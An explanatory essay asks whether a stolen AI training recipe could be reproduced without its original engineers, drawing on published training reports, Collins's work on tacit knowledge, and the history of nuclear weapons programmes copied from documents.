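# Whether a Written AI Training Recipe Works Without the Engineers Who Wrote It

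## What a training recipe contains and what it means to copy one

A training recipe is the written account of how engineers trained an AI model. It includes the architecture, data mixture, optimizer settings, schedule, code and configuration files. Frontier AI companies keep most of this secret. A rival that stole a recipe might save years of experiments, but only if it could make the recipe work without the people who wrote it. That could be difficult because engineers know things about their systems that they never write down, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. How much this missing knowledge matters depends on which documents leak and what counts as success.

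### How a large training run works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values for them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of such a search. The largest model it describes, which is a convenient example, has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them to process any one piece of text.

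The work begins with text. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary (about 250,000 entries in this case), and replaces each token with a number. Engineers pack the tokens into sequences and the sequences into batches. Here a sequence held 8,192 tokens and a batch held 4,096 sequences, or about 34 million tokens. At every position in the batch the model predicts the next token, and the loss measures how badly it did:

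L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of predictions, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Near the end of the first phase of the K2 run, the loss averaged 0.88, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41% (the geometric mean).

The software then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and the optimizer uses it to adjust the weights. In the simplest scheme, each new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times its gradient. The K2 Team used a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second so that all parameters move by comparable amounts, and it also shrinks every weight slightly each time. One pass through this cycle is a step. The flagship took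 450,000 steps over 15.1 trillion tokens. Its learning rate rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps and then stayed there, apart from a second short warm-up when the team changed the data mixture partway through. This first stage, pretraining, uses most of the compute.

No single chip can hold such a model. The K2 Team split each layer across the eight chips of one server, gave each server a different share of every batch, and combined the resulting gradients at each step. Communication between chips reduces the gain from adding more of them, and a large part of the engineering is keeping that loss small. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 220-billion-parameter model on up to 12,288 processor units of a supercomputer, with about 90% of the ideal speed-up relative to 384 units.

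At that scale hardware fails routinely, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. It uses "restart" for resuming from the latest checkpoint, "rollback" for resuming from an earlier one, and "intervention" for a deliberate human change to the configuration, data or code.

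After pretraining, a model can continue text but does little else reliably. In the next stage, which the K2 Team calls mid-training, the team trained the flagship on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data while lengthening the sequences from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. The last stage, post-training, took about 13 days. The team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of each attempted task and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It then merged the five versions' weights into one model and refined that model on demonstrations.

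### Three grades of leak

Much of a recipe is a list of settings and their values. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains small open models, prints the main parts of a configuration file for a one-billion-parameter test model. They fit on a page and include three datasets with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sixteen layers, a learning rate of 0.0005 that falls to a tenth of that, and 20,000 steps. According to the surrounding text, the model was trained on 45 billion tokens, but the batch size and step count in the file multiply out to about 31 billion. Someone copying the recipe would have reason to wonder which figure to follow, while anyone on the team could quickly clear it up.

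A thief might get much less than the file, or much more. The least useful leak is a summary of the kind that companies publish as technical reports. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a relatively detailed example. For its larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, it gives the number of layers, the width of each, the optimizer settings, the peak and final learning rates and the largest batch size. It describes the data in a few paragraphs, which name broad categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents) but not their shares. It also omits smaller details, such as the starting batch size, which it calls only "a small size." It says the larger model begins with a "longer stage" of one kind of attention than the smaller model had, but not how much longer. DeepSeek also describes two techniques that kept training stable and says it does not fully understand why they work.

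Gaps like these are normal. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, notes that the makers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama publish weights and enough detail to run the models, but withhold the exact training text, its order and the full training state, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the original run. A thief would not need to reconstruct it exactly, since an equally good model would be as useful as an identical one.

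The middle grade consists of working files: the code, configurations and lists of data. Two public releases show how complete these can be. The K2 Team released 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with code, intermediate checkpoints and versioned datasets so that outsiders can retrace every stage. Both include weights, which someone who stole only a recipe would lack, and a thief with only a list of the data would still have a lot of work to do to obtain it. But files like these remove most of the guessing about numbers.

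Most of what the files omit is the reasoning behind the settings. The K2 configuration sets a batch of 34 million tokens. The team first planned to use twice that, close to the batch DeepSeek used for an earlier model, but halved it after trials on small models in which the smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 3 to 5%. (On text held out from training, the gain was smaller, and in one trial it vanished.) A rival that wants to change the batch to suit a different number of chips can't tell from the file how far it can safely go. Some decisions were never in the code. The K2 monitoring program resumes a troubled run from a checkpoint, and can do so repeatedly from the same one. The team deliberately left that loop in as a signal to an engineer, who then judges how far to roll back.

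The fullest leak would be an archive with run logs, failed experiments, post-mortems and staff messages. Its nearest public counterpart is the record kept by Marin, an open laboratory that documents its code, experiments and mistakes as it goes and discusses them on a public chat server. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* pairs each experiment with its discussion thread, its logs and usually a one-line conclusion. In the retrospective on the laboratory's 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's engineers also list the fixes that failed, credit one idea to a tip from an outside researcher, and blame "some hubris" for their decision to start without a known stabilising component after a smaller model had trained well without it. The final configuration shows none of that. It also doesn't show which decisions were improvised. In the retrospective on their earlier 8-billion-parameter model, Marin's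 engineers write that they had not planned its phases in advance and decided on them as deadlines and new data came up.

With an archive like this, a newcomer can answer many of the questions that working files leave open. But it omits whatever the staff took for granted, and a company's private messages probably omit more than Marin's do, because Marin writes for strangers. The newcomer also can't tell from it which few of its hundreds of experiments will matter on a different cluster. Marin's own engineers had the whole archive when they scaled their recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The recipe "mostly transferred", but the exception forced them to change the architecture mid-run.

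### What counts as success

A rival could claim to have copied a recipe in three different senses. In the weakest sense, the training run gets through its planned tokens and produces a usable checkpoint. In a more demanding sense, the run reaches the intended loss. In the strongest sense, the finished system matches the original on the tasks people want it for.

The intended loss is meaningful only for a particular text and tokenizer. Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia shows a lower loss than one trained on web pages, since encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, but is no more capable. The K2 flagship's loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 0.98 at the end of the second, eight trillion tokens later, because the team had changed the data mixture in between. A rival using its own data therefore cannot take its target loss from a stolen log. It needs either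 the original model's measured loss on a fixed body of test text or its own forecast from smaller runs.

How well a copy matches the original in use depends heavily on the later stages of training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the K2 flagship scored 70.7% after the first part of mid-training and 84.9% after the last, with only about a twentieth as many tokens in between as in all of pretraining. A rival could copy pretraining perfectly and still end up with a clearly worse product. It could also have a silent fault, an error that degrades the model without crashing the run or visibly affecting the loss, and discover it only through tests like these.

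A "first attempt" is the rival's first run at full size, so small trials beforehand do not count against it. Strictly defined, the attempt succeeds only if the rival never has to start again from the beginning, but a looser definition requires only that the rival reach the intended result within some extra budget fixed in advance.

The strict version of the test gives odd verdicts on teams running their own recipes. Hugging Face fails because it restarted its SmolLM3 model after one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run passes because its engineers always had a checkpoint to return to, although they changed the architecture partway through and discarded a complete final phase of 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what went into the finished model. The K2 flagship also passes, despite 40 rollbacks in pretraining. The strict test is a poor guide to whether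 a stolen recipe was worth having, because it penalises an early restart that wastes little compute more than a late repair that wastes a lot.

For the loose version, one can use the compute overhead factor, K, which is a project's total compute, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run. SmolLM3 used 437,760 GPU-hours in all, of which the main run took 276,480, so K was about 1.6. A rival allowed a K of 2 could lose one entire run if it did no experiments. Published costs often omit this overhead. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and trial runs. A good recipe ought to lower K, because most of the experiments have already been done. Unfamiliarity with the recipe raises K, and the definition doesn't tell us which effect is larger.

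### The rival, and what RAND concludes about it

The case to examine is a rival with its own chips, data and competent engineers, and with the stolen documents in one of the three grades. It has not hired any of the people who wrote them, and it does not have the finished model's weights.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched. Large training datasets are public, and about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) came from collections that NVIDIA had released. A small team can also be enough. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept that run going on most days. But these are people who know their systems well, so the examples don't show that an equally small team without that experience could do the same. Hugging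 Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams improve by training often.

The most direct published treatment of such a theft is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It examines how a company might protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It uses the training recipe as an example of something that exists in several places at once, as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can attack any of the three. A thief who takes only the documents therefore gets only part of the recipe.

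Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though an actor without these could sell it to someone better equipped or use part of it to close a particular gap. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, with no further research. A thief with a recipe must still train a model, but can apply the recipe to several generations of models and adapt it to their own machines. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. Someone who stole it before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but would have had an advantage in every model they trained afterwards.

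This is a reasoned judgement that the RAND study did not test. The 20 experts RAND consulted rated how feasible various kinds of theft are and how well defences would hold. They were not asked how well a thief could use what was stolen, and RAND declined to quantify the impact of any particular theft. The condition is hard to dispute for compute and data, because both can be counted, but "engineering talent" is vaguer. The rival described here already meets the condition if general competence is enough, but if the talent must include experience with the specific system in the documents, the rival would first have to gain that experience through its own training runs.

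## Tacit knowledge and its kinds

Whether general competence would be enough depends on what kind of knowledge the documents leave out. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, gave the subject its name and its slogan: "we can know more than we can tell." Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes the line along with Polanyi's example, which is that we can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. Polanyi also supplied a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve of radius r, where v is the speed:

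r ∝ v²/α

Nobody rides by working this out, and someone who had memorised it would still fall off.

Thornton points out that the slogan could mean either that we can't tell everything we know at once or that we can never tell some of it. The difference matters to someone holding stolen documents, because a more thorough archive would contain what the engineers never wrote down, but not what nobody can put into words.

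The sociologist Harry Collins built on this ambiguity in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping it to themselves, or they may not realize the listener needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what we can do with our bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bike. Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practices, and people learn it by taking part. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine could take over much of the baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread.

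Collins thinks that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to make the third explicit. He adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who in every case needs to spend time with someone who already knows. So a failed attempt to copy something from documents doesn't by itself show which kind was missing.

### The TEA laser

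Collins's ideas grew out of a study of a laser. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when other lasers of this kind had not got much beyond half that. At such pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the beam instead of along it, so the device was called the "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

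*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to: a defence laboratory, another government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. *New Scientist* carried a note in January 1970, the first journal article followed in June, and papers citing that article then appeared at about thirteen a quarter. Preprints and internal reports also circulated. Apart from the Canadian originators, every laboratory that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a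 working laser. Knowing someone who had the information but had never built a laser did not help, and two respondents described failed attempts to learn from such a person, who "had all the particulars".

Contact did not guarantee success either. Builders often failed after a visit and went back for more visits and calls. One British group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins remembers "a very clean result" in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with successful builders and no one with a failed laser had. His messier 1974 account is probably a better guide to what happened.

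Some of what builders learned from each other was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes someone working from a circuit diagram, who would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. A single sentence in an article would have solved the problem, but at first the successful builders didn't know it was needed, because they had copied the short wire from existing designs without knowing why it mattered.

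Thornton objects that if nobody knew about the wire, it is odd to call this knowledge of any kind. The copying preserved a feature that happened to be important. This kind of copying is much easier in software. A circuit diagram leaves out the length of a wire, but a copy of a program includes every setting in it, even if nobody has noticed that the setting matters.

The laser builders' documents were also poor. Collins concluded that the early articles were meant to establish little more than who had got there first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article never contains enough to let anyone else do the work. In 2021, however, Collins said the journals had contained "very good information", which is hard to reconcile with this. Competing universities let visitors in and answered their questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing. People who write for their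 own colleagues don't have this competitive reason to hold back, so a stolen internal archive should be much more useful than those articles.

The closest equivalent to a leak of working files in Collins's study was a later article with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory that decided to build from it first telephoned its authors to check the stated tolerances, and after the call it switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins published before the outcome was known, so the study does not include a result for its best test of good documents.

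Two other findings should encourage a rival. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, so capable people could get a long way without being taught. Some of the difficulties were also imaginary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it could not manage. Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Electrodes that another British laboratory had filed roughly to shape from templates worked well, as did an American laboratory's, which were lengths of aluminium banister rail.

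Collins warned that the field he studied was unusually well suited to his argument. It was new, so scientists had not absorbed its skills during their training, and it was experimental, so much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. Other researchers have since applied the idea to very different fields, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi did with nuclear weapons design.

### What the Glasgow physicists learned

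*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case that shows in more detail what passes between people. Collins followed attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. The slower the ringing fades, the higher the crystal's "quality factor", or Q. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million at room temperature. For about 20 years no Western laboratory got above roughly 50 million, and some scientists doubted the Russian results.

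In 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian returned to Glasgow in June 1999, and after another week's work the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

Most of what the visitor taught the Glasgow physicists could have gone into a paper. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and he pumped less air out of the chamber for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of preparation. The Moscow group's book already recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It also included a drawing of a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic. The right amount of fat was harder to convey. One Glasgow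 physicist judged it by looking at the band of grease on the crystal and said there was "a feel for what's enough".

The group thought the most important lesson was patience. They had been accepting a value once several runs agreed, while the Russian would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he accepted one. Collins therefore suggested that scientists report how many runs their first success took and how many a success takes now, so that readers know how long to persevere. Journal articles rarely include these numbers, but a reader with a stolen archive of complete run logs could count the failures.

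### Four things that are not tacit knowledge

Secrets are the most obvious source of confusion. Collins classes them as relational tacit knowledge because an outsider is in the same position whether the insiders are hiding something or have failed to mention it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that such cases show how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit is. Soler and Zwart (2013) sensibly suggest always specifying for whom the knowledge is tacit, and when. A learning rate in a confidential file is secret from outsiders but explicit to the company's staff, and it becomes explicit to thieves once they steal the file. For someone who has the documents, only knowledge that is missing from all of them can be tacit.

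Details that nobody bothered to record are tacit in Collins's weakest sense, though the people who know them could write them down in an afternoon. A rival can't ask those people, so it has to find the details by experiment. For example, DeepSeek described its starting batch size only as "small." Trying several values would take some compute, but the rival could stop once it found one that worked.

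Other facts are true only of one site's equipment. The Glasgow group adopted the Russian's habit of greasing the thread with human skin, found that only some people's grease worked, and recorded in the laboratory notebook when they had switched "from George-grease back to Fred-grease". The note is completely explicit, but it doesn't help a laboratory that has no access to Fred's grease. A rival with a different cluster needs the equivalent facts about its own machines, and the engineers who wrote the recipe don't know those facts either.

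Experts who make a judgement under uncertainty may not know anything that others don't. One of the laser builders told Collins he had four theories of how the device worked that contradicted each other. Experts also disagreed over Marin's loss spikes, so at least some of them were wrong. An engineer's confident decision to let a run continue might reflect know-how or a lucky guess. To tell which, one would have to check whether experienced engineers make better decisions than competent newcomers who see the same logs.

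### Four examples from training

A learning rate is the easy case, since even a summary often gives it.

The reason for a setting is usually relational tacit knowledge. A full archive would probably include the trials behind a choice like the K2 Team's batch size, and some of the discussion around them. It would be less likely to include reasons that everyone on the team already knew, for example that a value came from the previous model and nobody had seen a need to change it.

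A workaround for one cluster will be in the code, quite possibly as a line with no explanation. The rival might keep that line and, like the laboratory that struggled to machine its electrodes, work hard to meet a requirement it doesn't have. To avoid this, it needs to know the reason for the line, which only the fuller archive might supply.

An experienced engineer's sense that a loss spike will pass is much harder to classify. It is more like recognising a face than a bodily skill, and it need not belong to a community. Soler and Zwart note that Collins's scheme seems to have no place for tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual, and this looks like an example. An archive could not contain the sense itself, but it could contain the loss curves from which the engineer acquired it and what happened after each spike. A newcomer could study hundreds of these, whereas the Glasgow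 physicists had no such collection of grease bands. Studying old curves may not teach as much, though, as being responsible for a run while the loss is climbing.

### Is the rest merely unwritten?

One objection is that most know-how in software is unwritten rather than deeply tacit. Software takes little manual skill, so somatic knowledge hardly matters, and the code describes exactly what the computer will do. The laser case partly supports this objection. Taber (2013), in a review of Collins's book, gives the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories as an example of collective tacit knowledge, but Collins himself says that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. If the same is true of training, a rival with a full archive could use experiments to recover most of what the archive leaves out, and its main problem would be the time and compute this would take.

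The usual reply is that judgement and team practice are different. The K2 Team let an engineer decide how far to roll back a troubled run, presumably because no simple rule would do. A team that has worked together also knows whose worries to take seriously and how much unexplained variation in a test score it can tolerate. That last judgement is much like the baker's. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that we can explain such abilities without supposing that a group holds knowledge collectively. The question matters to a rival deciding whether to hire one engineer or a whole team, but a rival that has hired nobody lacks the knowledge on either view.

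A rival that lacks the original engineers' tacit knowledge may have its own to use instead. Collins found no sign that any of the deepest, language-like kind of knowledge had to pass from Moscow to Glasgow, because the two groups already shared it as physicists. Engineers who have trained large models elsewhere likewise bring their own judgement and working habits. These may fit the stolen recipe badly at first, but much of the knowledge that can't be written down is common to the whole profession, and a company could have written down much of what only its own staff know. The objection is therefore mostly right about a rival with experience at a similar scale. It is weaker for a competent team that has only trained much smaller models, since some of the judgement it needs may come only from running large ones.

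## What nuclear weapons programmes show about working from documents

Several states have tried to build an atomic bomb with the help of someone else's plans, and historians know a good deal about the results. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on that history to argue that bomb designers rely so much on tacit knowledge that rebuilding the weapon from documents would be more like reinventing it than copying it. The evidence comes from the making of the first bomb, interviews with designers, and the bomb's spread to other countries. MacKenzie reprints it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

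### How Los Alamos underestimated the engineering

By April 1943 physicists understood the bomb in outline. Robert Serber, a theorist, explained the idea in five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico. Some leading physicists thought little remained to be done except producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its job would be too easy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, guessed that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

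Many of the extra people worked on engineering. They had to learn to purify and shape unfamiliar metals, make explosives more precisely than any earlier use required, and build instruments fast enough to record their trials. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, but ended up designing and testing most of it themselves.

Some of the knowledge the Los Alamos physicists lacked could have been written down. In the spring of 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples, and they had to abandon the design they had planned for it. A spy could have passed on that fact in a sentence. Other gaps were harder to fill from documents. The laboratory's early analysis of the replacement design was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple intuitions that made sense of it reportedly came from discussions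 with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists might have needed only written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but the historians who compiled it did not have this question in mind. The misjudgement made the work slower and more expensive, but the first test, in July 1945, succeeded.

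### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos or its younger rival, Livermore, in California. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, but the two sociologists could ask how designers work and what they rely on.

Designers still needed intuition, even though they had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines and had always had the world's fastest machines to run them on. They said that the programs left out major pieces of physics and contained quantities that theory could not supply, which they had to set by comparing predictions with test explosions. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it, and sometimes a program gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood.

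The designers filled these gaps with what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which small variations in a weapon would matter. They said a physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy. A third tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but couldn't. Much of the judgement was collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production. Production also relied on judgement. Plant workers filled gaps in the specifications, and designers at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system about parts with a nick or scratch that might matter.

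Some older interviewees remembered a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. During the pause, designers came to trust their computer programs more, particularly as some senior staff left. After the pause, a test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. It isn't clear that the departed staff would have caught the error. The laboratories had mainly lacked feedback from real explosions, which neither documents nor mentors could have replaced.

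Many designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing at the time of the interviews and had an interest in saying that computers could not replace experience, which is one reason to discount what they said. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few who favoured a ban said the same about tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had some reason to say the opposite. Spinardi (1998) later argued more generally in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that they tend to take sides according to their interests.

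I find a different limitation more serious. -

The interviewees had worked mainly on highly refined weapons, close to the point where a small change can cause failure. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that basic designs tolerate more error and that the role of judgement in them is more open to dispute.

### What "uninvention" means

If essential knowledge exists only in people and their practice, it can die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention. They imagine that all design and production of nuclear weapons stops for about two generations. The textbooks, diagrams and instructions would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of what the original builders learned by doing.

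MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in several ways. New builders would know that a bomb is possible, which the first builders did not, and could concentrate on approaches that had worked. They could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and conventional explosives, and could buy equipment that earlier programmes had to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out a shorter route to a cruder weapon. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, adds that South Africa to some extent took such a route. With these qualifications, their claim is that working from documents would add effort and delay, which is much weaker than saying that nobody could build a bomb that way.

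### The Soviet and British copies

If tacit knowledge matters, copying a bomb should be slow, and the copy may differ from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the programmes' dates, which are approximate for China and India:

| Country | Work began | First test | Help from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
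| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and some Soviet papers |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | Uncertain |

The Soviet programme is the clearest case of working from stolen documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, already had a Soviet design under way, but he and his colleagues decided that copying the American bomb would be safer.

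An official questioned Khariton's request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, and Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Some of this work was perhaps checking, since relying on a spy's papers alone would have been rash. The worst difficulties were in engineering. The scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the programme brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The first test succeeded in August 1949, with a device very close to the American one.

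Production was therefore a much larger obstacle than design, and missing know-how caused delay at most. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with the help of the Los Alamos staff. The documents allowed the Soviet team to pursue fewer approaches at once, and the work might have taken even longer without them, so the comparison with the American schedule does not show that they were of little use.

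More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave their written records behind, and an American law of 1946 ended the collaboration. They wrote a working manual from memory, with particular help from Fuchs, who remembered the details unusually well because of his spying. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was sketchy.

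In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of whom worked on weapons. The British found that they could not simply duplicate the American bomb. They changed the design in 1950 because of concerns about safety in flight, and changed it again in 1951. They solved some production problems only at the last moment, but the first test, in October 1952, succeeded.

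Michael Aaron Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that the Soviet Union relied on Fuchs's documents and Britain on Fuchs himself. Britain took a year longer despite having his personal experience to draw on. It also had less money for producing plutonium, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his programme the highest priority. The comparison can't isolate the value of experience, but it does suggest that resources can outweigh it. The British experience also suggests that hiring one or two insiders may not fill the gaps in a set of documents, because each insider knows only part of the work.

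### Delay, failure and the first test

Livermore had the fullest access to documents of these laboratories, but the worst start. When it opened in 1952, its cleared staff could consult the Los Alamos diagrams and data, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed, and a third, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. They did not succeed until March 1955. Dennis takes this as evidence that competent people with all the written information can still lack the necessary skill. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had tried novel materials. The documents described what Los Alamos had built, and were much less useful for predicting how a changed design would perform.

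By contrast, the programmes outside the United States all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and count it as evidence against a strong version of their own argument. (They wrote before North Korea's first test, in 2006, which produced a much smaller explosion than intended.) The record is less surprising than it looks, because a test came only after years of work on components. Los Alamos alone used more than 20,000 explosive castings in trials, and plutonium was so expensive that nobody had reason to economise on preparation. A successful first full-scale test can therefore follow many failures that don't appear in the test record.

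Pakistan may come close to being a country that received a bomb design and did not have to make its own nuclear material, like an AI developer that has a recipe and already has chips. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Dennis cites news reports that enough enriched uranium for two bombs came with it in 1982. Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master the design. If the reports are right, a shortage of material can't explain the whole delay. But they rest largely on officials' statements and press accounts, and it is too unclear when the work began or how intensive it was to say how much time the missing know-how added.

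Iraq's programme is the closest to an example of failure. It began in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a lot of foreign equipment, but had no weapon by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress its lack of skilled personnel, which held back both the production of enriched uranium and the design of a weapon. Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route. The war then cut the programme short, so nobody can tell whether it would have failed or only taken longer.

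*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) finds that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They usually acquired skills by sending some of their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civil nuclear programmes, and bringing them home. Trial and error could supply practical details that were still missing. Iranian engineers had ample information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of theirs broke apart. They eventually traced the fault to how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work in learning this.

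Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports this if early failures include failed components and trials as well as failed tests. He also argues that tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier over time. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed one of its inventor's students to get it working. Today a company can buy an advanced accelerator for industrial use. Suppliers can build much of what was once personal skill into equipment, though the buyer must still learn to operate it.

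### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, Livermore tested whether newcomers could design a bomb from public sources. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire one. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, the laboratory began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use open literature and unclassified computing, but no secret documents. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

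The laboratory had allowed one year, but the work took three years and about three person-years of labour, partly because the physicists chose the more difficult of two known approaches. They found it more interesting and thought it had more potential. They acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. In April 1967 their design underwent a hypothetical test. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, later told them that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

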